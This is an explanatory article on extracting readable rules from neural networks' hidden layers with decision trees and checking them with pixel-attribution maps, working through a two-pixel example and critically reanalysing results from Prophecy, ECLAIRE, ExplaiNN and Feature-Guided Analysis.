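# Extracting Readable Conditions from a Network's Hidden Layer and Checking Them with Pixel-Impact Maps

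## What is a condition on a hidden layer, and what could it explain?

An image classifier is a neural network that turns the pixels of a picture into a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9, and predicts the class with the highest score. To get from pixels to scores, the network computes a series of hidden layers, each of which is a list of numbers. Engineers don't specify what these numbers should mean. Training adjusts the network's calculations until the scores fit a large collection of labelled pictures. The finished network may be very accurate even though nobody can briefly explain why it put a particular picture in a particular class.

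Researchers have looked for explanations of a network's predictions in its hidden layers. Some search for short conditions on the values of hidden units, such as "unit 12 is above 3.1 and unit 40 is off", that accompany a given prediction or something visible in the picture. Others compute how much each pixel affects a chosen number inside the network and draw the result as a map. Together, the two methods would explain a prediction by giving a condition that accounts for it and showing what in the picture makes that condition hold.

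### A network small enough to run by hand

A unit, or neuron, is one number in a layer, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input. To compute that value, the network multiplies each number in the previous layer by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. A ReLU unit is therefore either "off", with an activation of exactly zero, or "on", with a positive activation.

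Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate their method on a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, which one can think of as a picture of two pixels. It has two hidden layers of two units each:

- first hidden layer: a = ReLU(x1 − x2) and b = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- second hidden layer: c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)
- outputs: y1 = c − d and y2 = d − c

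The network predicts class 1 if y1 is the larger output and class 2 if y2 is. On the input (1, −1), a = ReLU(2) = 2 and b = ReLU(0) = 0. Then c = ReLU(1) = 1 and d = ReLU(−1) = 0, so y1 = 1, y2 = −1 and the network predicts class 1. Units a and c are on, while b and d are off. Adding four more inputs gives a dataset of five, which is just large enough for counting.

| Input (x1, x2) | a | b | c | d | y1 | Prediction |
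|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | class 1 |
| (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | class 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | class 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | class 2 |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | class 2 |

### Conditions, rules and maps

A condition is a statement about the activations of one or more units that is true or false for each input. For example, "a is on and b is off" is true for (1, −1) and (0, −1) and false for the other three inputs, and it allows any values of c and d. Conditions can also use thresholds other than zero, such as "b is above 5".

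A rule adds a conclusion to a condition, such as "if a is on and b is off, the prediction is class 1." The conclusion can also be about something visible, for instance that a handwritten digit contains a closed loop. Three measures describe how a rule performs on a dataset. Its support is the number of inputs that satisfy the condition, here two. Its precision is the share of those inputs for which the conclusion is true, here two out of two, or 100%. Its recall is the share of inputs with a true conclusion that satisfy the condition, here two of the three inputs in class 1, or 67%.

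Loosening the condition to "a is on" raises support to four and recall to 100%, but (4, 3) now satisfies it too, so precision drops to 75%. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same trade-off between precision and recall at a realistic size, with 4,000 inputs that show some feature. A rule picks out 2,900 of them, along with 31 inputs that lack the feature. Its precision is 98.94% and its recall is 72.5%, so it doesn't explain the other 1,100 inputs with the feature.

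Rules extracted from trained networks vary a good deal in precision and recall. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) used decision trees to extract rules from a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One rule, for pictures that the network correctly labels 5, consists of twelve thresholds and has a support of 4,332 training pictures. On separate test pictures, it had 100% precision and 78.18% recall. A rule for the digit 2, which fixes the on/off state of 15 units, had 94.66% precision but only 18.44% recall.

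An attribution map, or saliency map, gives each pixel of one picture a score for its impact on a chosen number in the network, the target. A crude way to get such scores is to replace one pixel at a time with a baseline, a value that stands for "absent", and see how far the target moves. Take (1, −1) with a baseline of zero. If the target is y1, blanking x1 lowers it from 1 to 0.5 and blanking x2 lowers it to 0.3, so the map reads 0.5 and 0.7. If the target is b, blanking x1 changes nothing, while blanking x2 lifts b from 0 to 1. One picture thus yields quite different maps for different targets. (The formulas in practical use are more elaborate than this.)

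### Why not write the rules about pixels?

Rules about pixels have two problems, even though pixels are the one thing in the network whose meaning is certain. The first is that there are too many possible pictures. A colour picture of only 50 by 50 pixels is a list of 7,500 numbers, and with 256 levels for each there are about 10^18,000 possibilities. The second is that single pixel values mean nothing to people. As *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) points out, nobody describes a picture by saying that its fifth pixel has the value 28. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, note that a rule can be entirely correct, because its pixel values guarantee the prediction, and still be close to useless to a human reader.

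Pixel rules also tend to cover few images. Shifting a handwritten 7 slightly to the left changes most of its pixel values, though it is still the same 7. Gopinath and colleagues found that conditions they translated back into the input space often covered very few inputs, sometimes one input and a few near-copies. They tested a collision-avoidance network for drones, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A single condition on its fifth hidden layer covered 109,417 of 384,221 inputs, but it took 3,600 conditions on the raw inputs to cover 5,532 of those inputs. On MNIST, their input conditions grouped pictures that looked alike pixel by pixel, while hidden-layer conditions grouped the same digit in different handwriting.

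The two-pixel network shows why a condition on a hidden layer can be shorter than the same condition on the inputs. In terms of the inputs, "c is on" means that either x1 + x2 is at most zero and x1 is greater than x2, or x1 + x2 is above zero and 3·x1 is greater than 7·x2. Each ReLU along the way can split the input space again, and a single hidden-layer condition covers many of the resulting pieces.

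The condition "c is on" has perfect precision and recall on the five inputs, but c is so close to the output that the condition nearly restates the prediction. A condition on a very early layer is too close to the input and has the same problems as a condition on pixels. Conditions on the layers in between may be more useful. According to *Summit* (2019), the common view is that units in early layers respond to edges and textures and units in later layers to parts and whole objects, but this is at best a tendency. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, write that hidden activations can look as incomprehensible as pixels. Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, write that units in intermediate layers rarely correspond to features such as "pointy ears", even where such features would suit the task.

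### Four claims that need separate evidence

Suppose someone presents a condition, a prediction and a picture with some pixels lit up. It is easy to take this as one finding. It contains at least four claims, and any of them can be true while the others are false:

- the condition predicts the output;
- the network relies on the condition;
- a person can read the condition;
- the highlighted pixels are what makes the condition true.

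Prediction is the easiest to check, by measuring precision and recall on inputs that were not used to find the rule. Separate inputs are needed because a large layer offers so many possible conditions that some will fit by accident. In one of their trials, Gopinath and colleagues looked for rules about the mistakes of CLIP, a network that matches pictures to captions. They had 497 pictures and 263,168 activations for each. A rule for wrong answers fitted its 21 training pictures perfectly, but its precision on new pictures was 36.36%.

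A hidden unit can predict the output perfectly without affecting it. Suppose the second layer of the small network had an extra unit e, with the same formula as c but no outgoing connections. "If e is on, the prediction is class 1" would then be true for every possible input. Setting e to zero would never change an output, whereas setting c to zero on the input (1, −1) makes both outputs zero and leaves no prediction. Because c and e always have the same activation, counting how often each is on when the network predicts class 1 cannot distinguish them. Showing that the network relies on a unit requires intervening, which means changing the unit's activation while leaving the rest of the computation alone and observing the effect on the output.

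Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, ran this kind of test on a vision transformer trained to count simple shapes. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and keeps a list of activations for each patch, plus one summary list from which it produces the answer. In the final layers, a simple classifier could read the number of objects from the activations of a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations with ones from a picture with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the count was hard to read from those patches, but swapping their activations changed the answer from 1 to 2.

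This is one network on an artificial task, and the late-layer result is partly due to the wiring, since late activations in a patch have few or no remaining steps to reach the summary list. But such wiring is common, and the gap also appears in tasks other than counting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes "leftover" information that later computation never touches, and *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a driving network in which a "passenger pickup" concept is active but has no bearing on what the car does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises treating a link between activations and a concept as a hypothesis to be confirmed by intervention, which seems right.

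Interventions need care too. If we force b from 0 to 1 on the input (1, −1) and keep a at 2, the condition "a is on and b is off" becomes false, but c is 0.8, d is still 0, and the network still predicts class 1. The condition was sufficient for the prediction but not necessary. The score y1 did fall, from 1 to 0.8, so whether the network "relies" on the condition depends on whether we mean the predicted class or the score. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to state exactly which quantity they mean and which changes they tried. Their cases come from language models, but the same applies to conditions on an image network.

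A highly precise rule is not necessarily readable, because readability depends on the reader. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, extracted rules for MNIST with an average test precision of 99.63% and an average length of 23.4 clauses. The rule for "2 or 7" had 42 clauses. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, require only that an explanation use terms people understand, so they count the source code of Linux as interpretable even though it is overwhelming. By that standard, length alone would not make a rule uninterpretable, but "unit 91 is above 3.06" fails until someone shows what unit 91 responds to.

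A readable explanation can be wrong about the network. Soria and colleagues construct a classifier that distinguishes royal penguins from emperor penguins by scoring how closely a picture resembles stored parts of training pictures. It labels one bird a royal penguin, 115 points to 47, and the explanation given is the strongest match, a royal penguin's beak. A second bird has the same royal beak score but also matches the emperor's beak and neck patch, so the classifier labels it an emperor penguin, 137 to 115. The explanation "it has a royal beak" fits both birds equally well, even though their labels differ.

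In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) present a system that explains a picture of a bee with a rule that entomologists wrote: green head and thorax, pollen on the hind legs, no fuzzy body, no dense hair on the hind legs. The rule reads well, but they state that it does not reconstruct how the classifier reached its decision. The missing property is usually called faithfulness, which means that an explanation matches what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

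A pixel-impact map marks places in an image but leaves the viewer to infer what mattered there, which is why Zhang and colleagues call it an implicit explanation. If the map highlights the bee's thorax, the cause could be its colour, its hair or its outline. A map can also be less certain than the condition it depicts. Hoarau and colleagues find a smallest set of hidden units that guarantees a prediction and then project those units back onto the image as a heatmap. The guarantee covers the units but not the heatmap, which comes from a separate calculation that compares the image with an all-black one.

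The pixels a map highlights can depend on the value used to replace them. On the input (1, −1), the condition "a is on and b is off" still holds when x1 is set to zero but fails when x2 is, so a map with a zero baseline would highlight only x2. But if x2 stays at −1 and x1 rises to 2, b turns on and the condition fails. The condition therefore depends on x1 too, which the zero baseline missed. To support the claim about pixels, one has to change both the highlighted pixels and the others, with more than one kind of replacement, and check each time whether the condition still holds.

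## How are conditions learned from hidden activations?

An on/off condition can require each unit in a layer to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, so a layer of 50 units allows about 7 × 10^23 conditions, too many to check. Researchers therefore run the network on a large set of inputs, record the activations, and use a standard learning algorithm to find conditions that are associated with the output. Gopinath and colleagues did this with decision trees in 2019 and have since turned the procedure into a tool called Prophecy.

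### Growing a tree from five inputs

A decision tree sorts inputs into smaller groups by a series of yes/no tests. Here each test is about one hidden unit, such as "a is on", and the final groups are the tree's leaves. The tests on the way to a leaf, joined by "and", form a condition.

Prophecy runs the network on every input and records the activations in one layer. It then labels each input with the predicted class, with whether the prediction was correct, or with a mixture in which correct predictions keep their class and all mistakes share one label. Users can also supply their own labels. For a network that estimates aerofoil noise, Gopinath and colleagues labelled inputs by whether the estimate was within 0.192 of the true value. When the label is the predicted class, the rules describe what the network does, including its mistakes, because the true class isn't used.

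For the first hidden layer of the two-pixel network, the five inputs used earlier give these data:

| Input (x1, x2) | a | b | Is the prediction class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |

The algorithm picks the unit that best separates the labels, splits the inputs on it, and repeats this within each group. The tree in the 2019 paper splits on unit a first. Unit a is off only for (0, 1), which is in class 2, so that group needs no further splitting. The other four inputs include both classes, so the tree splits them on unit b. Unit b is off for (1, −1) and (0, −1), which are both in class 1. Both units are on for (1, 0) and (4, 3), which belong to different classes, and the layer has no third unit that could separate them.

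Prophecy keeps only pure leaves, whose inputs all have the same label. It therefore keeps "a is on and b is off" as a condition for class 1, with a support of two, but discards "a is on and b is on". It would discard a leaf with 5,000 inputs in class 1 and a single exception, just as it would a leaf split evenly between two classes. This lowers recall. For example, (1, 0) is in class 1, but none of the remaining conditions cover it.

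The condition also depends on the order of the splits. A common measure of the mix of labels in a group is the chance that two random draws from the group have different labels, with the first input put back before the second draw. This measure is the default in the software library that Prophecy uses. The chance is 0.48 for all five inputs. Splitting on a lowers the average to 0.30, and splitting on b lowers it to 0.27. A tree grown by this measure would therefore split on b first and stop at the two inputs with b off, which gives the shorter condition "b is off".

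The conditions "b is off" and "a is on and b is off" do equally well on the five inputs because none of those inputs turns both units off. The input (−1, 0) does, and it makes every later value zero, so the two outputs tie. The longer condition holds in general. If b is zero, then c = 0.5a and d = 0, so y1 is the larger output whenever a is on.

Prophecy sorts the surviving conditions by support and then measures their precision and recall on separate inputs. It can also pass a condition to a solver, which tries to prove the rule for every possible input.

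### On/off conditions and thresholds

The 2019 method used only on/off conditions, which in a ReLU network test whether a neuron's value is above zero. Prophecy now also allows a threshold at any value, which can split the mixed leaf. The input (1, 0) has b = 1 and (4, 3) has b = 7, so a threshold of 4, halfway between them, separates the two. The condition "a is above 0.5 and b is at most 4" covers all three inputs in class 1 and no others, which raises recall from 67% to 100%.

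This condition does not hold in general. The input (2.05, 1.45) gives a = 0.6 and b = 3.5, which satisfies the condition, but the network predicts class 2. The network predicts class 1 exactly when b is less than 2.5 times a. A condition that compares each unit with a fixed number can only approximate this slanted boundary in steps. The cut at 4 reflects where the five inputs happened to lie.

In many networks, activations can be negative, so there is no natural "off" value and any on/off condition needs a convention. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which studies a network trained on the board game Othello, counts a unit as on if its activation exceeds a tenth of its maximum on the training data. Letting the algorithm choose thresholds avoids fixing one such rule for all units, but gives it many more conditions to choose from. On 1,000 inputs, an on/off unit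 can split the data in one way, whereas a unit with 1,000 different values can split it in 999 ways.

### Three MNIST rules and the choice of layer

The MNIST rules for 2 and 5 mentioned earlier come from a small network that ends in a layer of 32 units followed by a layer of ten. Gopinath and colleagues also give a rule for the network's mistakes:

| Conclusion | Layer | Condition | Training support | Test precision | Test recall |
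|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correctly labelled 2 | 32 units | on/off state of 15 units | 917 | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| correctly labelled 5 | 10 units | 12 thresholds | 4,332 | 100% | 78.18% |
| any mistake | 32 units | 7 thresholds | 54 | 80% | 30% |

All three had 100% precision on the training pictures because Prophecy discards impure leaves, so only the test columns are evidence of how good the rules are.

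The rule for 5 looks much the best, but it is close to the definition of predicting a 5 and doesn't explain how the network recognises one. The ten units in its layer are the network's scores for the ten digits. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and every other score to be below some limit, which is 2,664 for 9 and under 1,800 for the other eight digits. A picture that meets the rule therefore has a high score for 5 and clearly lower scores for nearly all the other digits. The rule does add a margin, which may be why none of the test pictures it picked out was a mistake.

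The rule for 2 comes from one layer earlier and more plausibly describes an intermediate step. But it covers fewer than a fifth of the correctly labelled 2s, because several paths through the tree lead to the same digit and each path is a separate rule. A full explanation of "2" at this layer would list all of these rules.

Gopinath and colleagues had warned in 2019 that a condition in a layer too close to the output may simply cover everything that leads to that output, which is uninteresting. An algorithm that looks only for predictive conditions will tend to choose them from such layers. In *YASENN*, Zharov, Korzhenkov and colleagues (2018) considered growing one tree on the activations of all layers together, but decided against it because the tree might use only the last layers, which are the most closely associated with the prediction. Instead, they grow one tree per layer, in order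 from the input, and train each tree on what the earlier trees failed to predict. An input's route through the network then becomes a short code that lists the leaf it reached in each tree.

Conditions in earlier layers tend to be more numerous and narrower. Gopinath and colleagues counted the conditions for the advice "clear of conflict" at each of the first five layers of their drone network, which has six hidden layers of 50 units each. The fifth layer gave 834 conditions, and the broadest covered 109,417 inputs. The third gave 3,923, and the broadest covered 26,134. The trend is not steady, however, as the broadest condition in the second layer covered about 51,700. Even in late layers, rare outputs are split among many narrow conditions. For "weak left", the fifth layer gave 776 conditions that together covered 3,742 inputs, or fewer than five each on average.

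Conditions in an early layer can still be useful. In another experiment, Gopinath and colleagues took a larger MNIST network with eight hidden layers and learned conditions on the 4,608 units of its first pooling layer, the third of the eight. They kept the conditions whose accuracy on 5,000 validation pictures met a threshold. When a new picture satisfied one of these conditions, they skipped the rest of the network and returned the class that the condition predicted. With a threshold of 98%, running time fell by 22% and accuracy on a separate test set fell from 99.43% to 99.03%. They call this promising, and it may be as a way to save time, but mistakes rose by 70%, from 57 to 97 per 10,000 pictures. The experiment also shows that the third layer already contains much of the information needed to classify an easy digit.

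No single layer is correct in every case, so anyone who presents a rule should say which layer it comes from and how many steps of computation follow that layer. A rule from a layer near the end may just mean "this class has the highest score", which is worth checking.

### Overfitting in the CLIP test

The MNIST layers have at most 32 units, and the training set has 60,000 pictures. Prophecy's test on CLIP, the network that matches pictures to captions, involved far more activations than pictures. Gopinath and colleagues used CLIP to tell cars from trucks, which it did with 98.12% accuracy on 5,173 pictures. They extracted and tested rules using 497 pictures, 400 that CLIP classified correctly and 97 that it got wrong. For each picture, they used 263,168 activations from the 18th layer, 1,024 for each of 257 positions in the picture.

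The best rule for "CLIP is correct" combined six thresholds. It covered 277 training pictures, and CLIP was correct on all of them. On the test pictures its precision was 66.99%, which should be compared with how often CLIP was correct on the test pictures overall. Gopinath and colleagues don't state this share, but it can be calculated from their table. The 277 pictures were 92.33% of those CLIP got right in the training set, so the training set had 300 of the 400 correct pictures and the test set had 100. The best rule for mistakes covered 21 training pictures, or 43.75% of the mistakes there, so the training set had 48 of the 97 mistakes and the test set had 49. CLIP was therefore correct on 100 of the 149 test pictures, or 67.11%.

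| Group of pictures (calculated) | Pictures | CLIP correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 348 | 300 | 86.2% |
| Test set | 149 | 100 | 67.1% |
| Test pictures that satisfy the "correct" rule | 103 | 69 | 67.0% |

The rule is no better than chance. It picks out 103 test pictures, of which 69 are correct, the same number expected from 103 pictures drawn at random. The rule for mistakes is barely better. It picks out 11 test pictures, of which 4 are mistakes, compared with 3.6 expected by chance. Gopinath and colleagues write that the rules show potential for capturing the logic behind CLIP's behaviour, but these numbers don't support that.

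Lift guards against this misreading. It is precision divided by the share of all inputs for which the conclusion is true, so a lift of 1 means that the condition carries no information about the conclusion. *BIRDNet* (2026), which builds networks out of logical rules, reports lift next to precision because a common class can inflate precision. The "correct" rule for CLIP has a lift of 1.00. The MNIST rule for 2 has a lift of about 9, since only about one test picture in ten is a 2.

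A worthless rule can fit 277 training pictures perfectly because the tree has so many units to choose from. Imagine ten pictures, five correct and five mistakes, and a unit that is on or off at random. The chance that this unit separates the two groups perfectly is 1 in 512, so among 263,168 such units, about 514 would do so. The tree faces groups this small near its leaves, where it can nearly always find a unit that separates them. In the two-pixel network, pure leaves were informative because two inputs with the same on/off pattern could have different labels, and the tree had no way to separate them. With hundreds of thousands of real-valued activations, some threshold will separate almost any two pictures, so pure leaves are almost guaranteed and don't show that a rule is useful.

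In a second experiment on the same pictures, Gopinath and colleagues used four labels: car correct, car wrong, truck correct and truck wrong. The best rule for "car correct" had a test precision of 59.09%, while that label's overall share was 34%, so this time the rule did better than picking pictures at random. But it may only separate cars from trucks. By the same kind of calculation, the test set had 71 cars and CLIP was right about 50 of them, so a rule that picked every car, whether or not CLIP was right, would have had a precision of 70%.

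Several precautions take little effort. The Othello study limits its trees to four successive tests and requires at least 50 examples in each leaf, which rules out most accidental fits. Its trees work in the opposite direction, predicting a hidden unit from the state of the board, but the same limits would work equally well here. One can also shuffle the labels and repeat the procedure. If the rules from shuffled labels have as much support as the real ones, that support is not evidence of a real pattern. And if someone uses held-out inputs to pick the best of many rules, they need another set to measure how good the chosen rule is, as in the experiment with the pooling layer.

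### Turning hidden conditions into rules about the inputs

Rule extraction from neural networks is much older than Prophecy. Methods from the 1990s such as TREPAN treated the network as a black box. *Bern2Edge* (2026) describes how TREPAN queries the network on many inputs and grows a decision tree from its outputs. Other methods of the time examined the network's internals, but most could only handle a single hidden layer.

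DeepRED extended this second approach to deep networks by working backwards one layer at a time. It writes rules for the output in terms of the last hidden layer, replaces each term in those rules with rules about the layer before, and continues until only inputs remain. The number of rules can grow rapidly. If a condition has three terms and each needs four alternative rules in the previous layer, the replacement produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and repeating it for the next layer multiplies them again.

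*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids the explosion in the number of rules with a method called ECLAIRE. Like Prophecy, ECLAIRE grows a tree on each hidden layer to predict the network's output. It then takes each condition from these trees as a whole, labels every training input by whether the condition holds, and grows a second tree that predicts this label from the inputs. A condition with three terms might then become four rules instead of 64. All the resulting rules form one large set that predicts a class by majority vote.

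One of their experiments shows that hidden layers can contain information that a tree cannot easily find in the inputs. Each input was a list of ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and its class depended on whether exactly one of the first two was above one half. Neither number is informative alone, so a tree that considers one number at a time has no useful first split. A tree grown on the inputs was right 52.6% of the time, and using the network's predictions as labels did not help. The network reached 96.6% accuracy, and the rules that ECLAIRE extracted from it reached 91.8%, with an average of 87 rules. Their version of DeepRED reached 87.3% but needed over 9,000 rules.

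ECLAIRE did much worse on a task with 26 classes, the letters of the alphabet. The network was 95% accurate, the extracted rules 55.7%, and an ordinary tree grown on the inputs 63.1%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that with so many classes, too few inputs satisfy any one hidden condition for the second tree to learn from them. Adding the raw inputs as one more layer raised the rules' accuracy to 64.9%, which suggests that the hidden layers contributed little.

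ECLAIRE has a more basic drawback for images. It uses the hidden layers as an intermediate step and produces rules about inputs. For an image, these would be rules about pixels, with all their problems. None of its six test tasks used raw pixels. Prophecy keeps its conditions in the hidden layer, where they can be short and broad, but someone still has to find out what the units respond to. Prophecy also doesn't try to cover every input, whereas ECLAIRE has to give an answer for each one, even if it is only a default class.

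Later work has mostly focused on making the output easier to read. *Extracting Interpretable Hierarchical Rules from Deep Neural Networks’ Latent Space* (2023) introduces EDICT, which arranges decision trees in a hierarchy to extract the concepts a network has learned. The paper reports that EDICT extracts rules faster than earlier methods that analyze a network's internals, and that its rules are more readable, while keeping accuracy competitive. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) learns rules that link each layer to the next and writes them as a logic program, so the intermediate steps stay visible.

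### Mining rules between layers

Prophecy and ECLAIRE both grow trees to predict an output. In *What's in the Box?*, Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021) instead look for groups of units in different layers that tend to be on together. Their algorithm, ExplaiNN, records which units are on for each input and searches for rules of the form "when the units in group X are on, those in Y usually are too". X can also be a group of classes, as in "when the class is husky, these five units are usually on".

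ExplaiNN's rules go from the class to the units, the reverse of Prophecy's. A Prophecy rule such as "if these units are on, the class is husky" can have perfect precision even if it applies to only a few huskies. The reverse rule, "if the class is husky, these units are on", has to be true of most huskies, but it may also be true of most wolves. A unit that is on for every picture would satisfy such a rule for every class, so ExplaiNN needs a way to leave out rules that are true but uninformative.

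The method treats rules as a means of compression. The best set of rules gives the shortest exact description of the whole table of activations, counting the length of the rules. The paper's supplement, *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, gives an example with 100 inputs and four items, A to D. A is present in 40 inputs, and B and C are also present in 30 of those. Listing separately where each item occurs takes about 376 bits. Adding the rule "if A, then B and C" reduces the total to 284 bits, including the bits needed to state the rule, so the rule is worth keeping. A rule about a unit that is always on would not shorten the description, because the unit's occurrences are already predictable.

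Activations are noisy, so ExplaiNN doesn't require every unit in a group to be on. For each rule, it chooses how many must be on, again by finding what gives the shortest description. If one is enough, the group works as an "or", and if all are required, it works as an "and". The "or" is needed for classes because a picture has only one class, so a rule about "husky and malamute" would never apply. However, recording units only as on or off discards how strongly they respond, which later layers may use.

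On VGG-S, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, one rule linked seven flat-faced dog breeds to five units in the last hidden layer. Prophecy would not normally find such a rule, because it searches for conditions that imply a single label, and the seven breeds share these units.

Fischer and colleagues also tested whether the network relies on the units in their rules. For each class, they zeroed the weights connecting these units to the class score, and compared the result with zeroing the same number of the class's weights at random. Zeroing the weights from the rules' units reduced accuracy much more for every class, in most cases to zero. The network then often predicted a related class, such as spotted salamander instead of fire salamander.

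Unlike a test of precision and recall, this test intervenes on the network. But random weights are a weak baseline. In the layer that feeds directly into a class's score, units that are usually on for that class are likely to have large positive weights to the score, and removing the largest weights would lower it whether or not a rule had identified them. A harder test would be whether zeroing the weights from the rules' units has a larger effect than zeroing the same number of the class's largest weights.

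## Do the conditions match things people can name?

Most of the rules so far predict a class, which the network already outputs. People who inspect a network often want to know whether its hidden layers contain information about things they can see in the picture, such as a shadow on a runway. To find out, they can start from a named feature and search for a condition that goes with it, or start from a single unit and search for a name that fits it.

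### Training the tree on a visible feature

Feature-Guided Analysis is a 2023 variation on Prophecy. The user supplies pictures labeled for visible features, such as "shadow present" or "shadow absent", and a separate decision tree learns to predict each feature instead of the network's class.

In the two-pixel network, every input except (0, 1) has the feature "the first pixel is brighter than the second". Unit a is on for exactly those four inputs, so the tree stops after one split, and the rule "if a is on, the first pixel is brighter" has 100% precision and recall. The input (4, 3) has the feature but is in class 2, so the rule describes something other than the prediction.

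The method's developers tried it on two larger networks. One of them, Boeing's TaxiNet, takes a picture of a runway as input and estimates how far the plane's nose is from the centre line and at what angle the plane is heading. They labelled 450 pictures by hand, learned rules from half of them and tested the rules on the other half. The rules were short, averaging 3.5 clauses, and some did well. For example, the rule for "shadow present" had three clauses, 100% precision and 69.2% recall.

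The average precision was 76.65%, but this includes a rule for "no skid marks" that scored 0%. As Formica and colleagues point out in their 2025 replication, only five training pictures satisfied that rule, so the test half probably contained very few pictures without skid marks. Leaving the rule out raises the average to 83.6%. Formica and colleagues ignore it when identifying the worst TaxiNet rule but include it in the average they compare with their own results. The poor result of the rule for "the plane is on the centre line" is harder to explain by a lack of examples. That rule covered 45% of such pictures in training without a mistake, but in 86.5% of the test pictures it picked out, the plane was not on the centre line.

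The second network, YOLOv4-Tiny, finds objects in street scenes. Its rules use a layer with 798,720 units and were learned from 2,000 pictures, with labels such as "pedestrian moving" and "vehicle parked". They had an average precision of 74.25% and an average recall of 32.13%. As with the CLIP rules, the units far outnumber the pictures, which raises the question of whether these scores are better than chance.

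The rules do better than chance, and we can tell this without knowing how common each feature was. Each feature has one rule for "present" and one for "absent". If both rules picked pictures at random, their precisions would equal the shares of pictures with and without the feature, which add up to 100%. The two precisions add up to 147% for pedestrians (70% and 77%) and to between 141% and 160% for the other three features. The rules are still far less informative than their perfect training precision would suggest.

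### A replication with easier labels

Formica and colleagues could not repeat the original experiments because the code and the TaxiNet images were not public. They wrote their own version of the code and applied it to MNIST and to microscope images of three types of lymphoma.

| Test | What the labels describe | Test precision | Test recall | Clauses per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | visible features of a runway | 76.65% | 61.88% | 3.5 |
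| YOLOv4-Tiny | objects in a street and what they are doing | 74.25% | 32.13% | 18.1 |
| MNIST | a digit or a group of digits | 99.63% | 60.30% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma | a type of lymphoma or a pair of types | 99.37% | 46.08% | 14.0 |

The new rules are much more precise, but they predict something easier. Ten of the fourteen MNIST features are the ten digits. The other four are groups: "2 or 7", "6 or 9", "line" for 1, 4 and 7, and "circle" for 0, 6, 8 and 9. The labels come from the digit's class, so a 2 with a loop at its base isn't labelled "circle", but a 6 with an open loop is. Formica and colleagues also removed misclassified pictures before growing the trees. Among the remaining pictures, those that show a 5 are the same ones for which the network predicts 5, so for single digits the task is nearly the one that Prophecy had already done.

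The lymphoma labels have a similar problem. The original 374 pictures each had a diagnosis, but Formica and colleagues cut them into 514,624 small patches, many of which might show no sign of disease. They kept the 442,398 patches that an existing network classified with a score above 95%, and used the classes it assigned as the three basic features. The other features are pairs of types, and because there are only three types, each pair means "not the third". About 69% of the patches belong to one of the first two types, chronic lymphocytic leukaemia and follicular lymphoma, so the rule for that pair has a lift of only 1.4, even though its precision is 99.06%.

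TaxiNet and YOLOv4-Tiny therefore give better evidence of how well hidden conditions match visible features. The replication mainly supports the weaker claim that short hidden-layer conditions can identify many members of the classes a network was trained to separate.

Even that claim has to be checked against the layers the rules use. Formica and colleagues took MNIST activations from three places: the first dense layer, in which every unit is connected to every number in the layer before; the same layer after its ReLU; and the last dense layer, which holds the ten class scores before they are turned into probabilities. Of the 13 MNIST rules they print in shortened form, eight use these scores. The rule for 3, for instance, begins by requiring the score for 3 to be above 7.00, so it largely restates the output, as Prophecy's rule for 5 does.

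The main result holds despite this objection. On another MNIST network, Formica and colleagues used only two earlier layers, with 120 and 84 units, and the rules had an average precision of 99.55% and a recall of 82.26%. None of the shortened lymphoma rules uses the class scores either.

Recall varies a good deal between trained networks of the same design. Formica and colleagues retrained this second MNIST network on seven different splits of the data, and average test recall ranged from 74.90% to 85.36%. Across five versions of a lymphoma network, it ranged from 67.43% to 90.06%. Precision changed by at most 2.3 percentage points. Because a rule's recall is specific to one trained network, someone who retrains the network has to extract and test the rules again.

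In a further experiment, Formica and colleagues extracted rules for all 375 groups of two, three or four digits. None of their four hand-picked groups was among the ten with the highest training recall, while "1 or 6" was. They take this as a sign that the network's reasoning doesn't follow human reasoning, but the evidence is thin. The "line" group reached 93.42% recall, less than a percentage point below the tenth-ranked group, and most of the top four groups (0 and 6, 4 and 9, 0 and 5, and 1 and 7) pair digits that look alike to people too.

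### Is a rule with 23 clauses readable?

Formica and colleagues say their rules are compact enough that engineers can probably interpret them, but they report no test with engineers. To save space, their table shows only the first and last clause of each rule.

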